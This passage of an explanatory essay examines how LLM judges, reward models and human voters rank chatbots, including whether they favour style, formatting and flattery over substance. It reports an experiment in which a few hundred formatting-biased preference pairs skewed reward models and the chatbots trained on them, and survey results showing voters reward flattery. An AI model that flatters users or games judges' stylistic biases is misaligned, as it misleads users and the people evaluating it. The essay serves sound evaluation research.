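Many benchmarks replace human voters with an LLM judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), Feuer and colleagues found that the preferences of such judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They concluded that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

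The newer results in *RSI Arena* are less one-sided. WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge rates chat answers, ranked the ten agent-trained chatbots almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.77 for a test of graduate-level science questions with fixed answers, 0.10 for one maths competition and −0.30 for another. With ten models, correlations between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. An LLM judge can therefore predict people's votes very well, but this doesn't show that it judges accuracy well.

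Format can also affect a ranking earlier, through the reward models that developers use in training. Zhang and colleagues tested how many biased examples it takes to change a reward model. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed those that contained the format being tested, and added a few pairs in which the winner had bold text or a list and the loser was the same answer without it. They then tested each reward model on 200 new pairs per format, which also differed only in formatting. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version.

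| Biased pairs added | Bold text preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Five hundred pairs, less than 1% of the data, were enough to strongly bias the reward models. When the researchers used these models to train a chatbot, it wrote more answers with bold text and lists. A developer could thus unintentionally produce a model that does well with voters who like formatting.

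The experiment made the bias easy to learn, because formatting was the only difference within each added pair and the formatted answer always won. Real preference data are much noisier. Bold text is also easier to recognize than generic prose, so the result doesn't show that 500 bland but fluent essays would have a similar effect.

### An LLM judge and expert writers

Two of the leaderboards for creative writing use very different judges. EQ-Bench uses an LLM, which writes a critique of each story and then gives it 22 scores, including ones for purple prose and for being unsurprising. The critiques in EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* show that this judge does notice generic writing. It criticized a science fiction story by an early GPT-4 model for presenting its conflict "in rather generic terms", and objected to a romance in which the narrator is drawn to someone "like a moth to a flame".

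For Hemingway-bench, professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and speechwriters, made more than 5,000 comparisons of texts without knowing which models had written them. The texts included emails to landlords and poetry in the style of the 1950s Beats. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in showing that automated judges fail. It reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI doesn't state how many comparisons it covers or how often the writers agreed with one another.

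One of its examples is a request for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The writers unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to one by the model ranked second on EQ-Bench. One writer counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of the second-ranked model's story and pointed out that it ends years after college. EQ-Bench's judge chose that story and preferred it on seven of nine criteria, all except avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". So the judge detected the excess but gave it too little weight.

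Here the judge rewarded showy prose, but not generic prose. In another example, the judge gave too much credit for specific detail. A mother wanted to send an angry text message, and the judge preferred a stiff, structured letter partly because it had "more specific details". The expert found the letter insulting and noticed that it contradicted the request.

The writers liked specific detail when it suited the piece. They praised Gemini 3 Pro for details such as how a grandmother made adobo, and marked down Llama 4 Maverick for verbose, generic text. Surge AI chose these examples from fiction and everyday writing, so they illustrate such a disagreement but don't show how common it is.

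Surge AI also criticizes Arena, arguing that casual voters spend only seconds on each pair and reward a strong first impression. But Hemingway-bench and Arena agree on some of the largest differences. The top three models on Hemingway-bench are Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In Arena's creative writing ranking of November 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was 35th, Gemini 3 Pro was 14th, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 27th or 33rd depending on its settings, all far above Llama 4 Maverick at 237th. The exact places aren't comparable, because Arena's list includes many models released after the Hemingway-bench results.

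### People who preferred substance to flattery

The strongest evidence that voters don't mainly reward style comes from HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI evaluation. Participants talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and picked the better one. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports results up to June 2026 from 23,707 people in the UK and the US, who cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

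To find out what people had rewarded, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on features such as how well the answer achieved the user's goal, how flattering it was and how verbose. It then compared how often the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering with how often the less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The first result was 2.49 times as common as the second (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60). If people had voted at random, the two would have been about equally common.

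The ratio leaves out votes that fit neither description, such as those where the more effective answer was also longer. Prolific also reports that style decided between 6.6% and 9% of contests and that effectiveness led style by 6 to 10 percentage points, so the ratio seems to cover only about a quarter of the votes. That lead has narrowed since mid-2025. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, so that style decides more of the votes.

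A second analysis used every vote whose conversation had been scored and compared the features directly. The numbers are odds ratios, so 1.28 means that an answer one standard deviation higher on that feature had 28% higher odds of winning. The last column controls for each model's overall quality.

| Feature | Without control for model strength | With control for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
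| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

People in HUMAINE rewarded flattery, but less than half as much as effectiveness after the analysis adjusted for the models' overall strength. They slightly penalized verbosity. The longer answer usually won in *RSI Arena*, but that study measured something different. It counted tokens, and some of its chatbots gave very short answers. In HUMAINE a language model scored verbosity, and its scores may have reflected only length that seemed unnecessary.

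HUMAINE's weak point is that its measure of substance also comes from a language model. If this model gives polished answers higher scores for what they achieve, and people like polish as well, a preference for polish will look like a preference for substance. Prolific avoided one form of circularity by not using the participants' own ratings of the answers as the measure, but it couldn't avoid this one. The scored features also predicted only about 66% of people's choices.

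An answer can achieve a user's goal without being specific. The feature in HUMAINE closest to specificity is how well an answer fits the user's own situation, which raised the odds of winning by 17% even after the researchers controlled for effectiveness. This suggests that people value answers tailored to them, but it doesn't show whether they value the same quality in an essay about a film.

Prolific also built a ranking with the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence removed. It correlated with the ordinary ranking at 0.99, so the order hardly changed, as with the film questions when the judge switched from grades to checklists. Among the top ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell the most, from fifth to tenth. Prolific warns that a stable order can hide a problem, because if every developer trained on these votes and every model became more flattering by the same amount, the ranking would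 stay the same.
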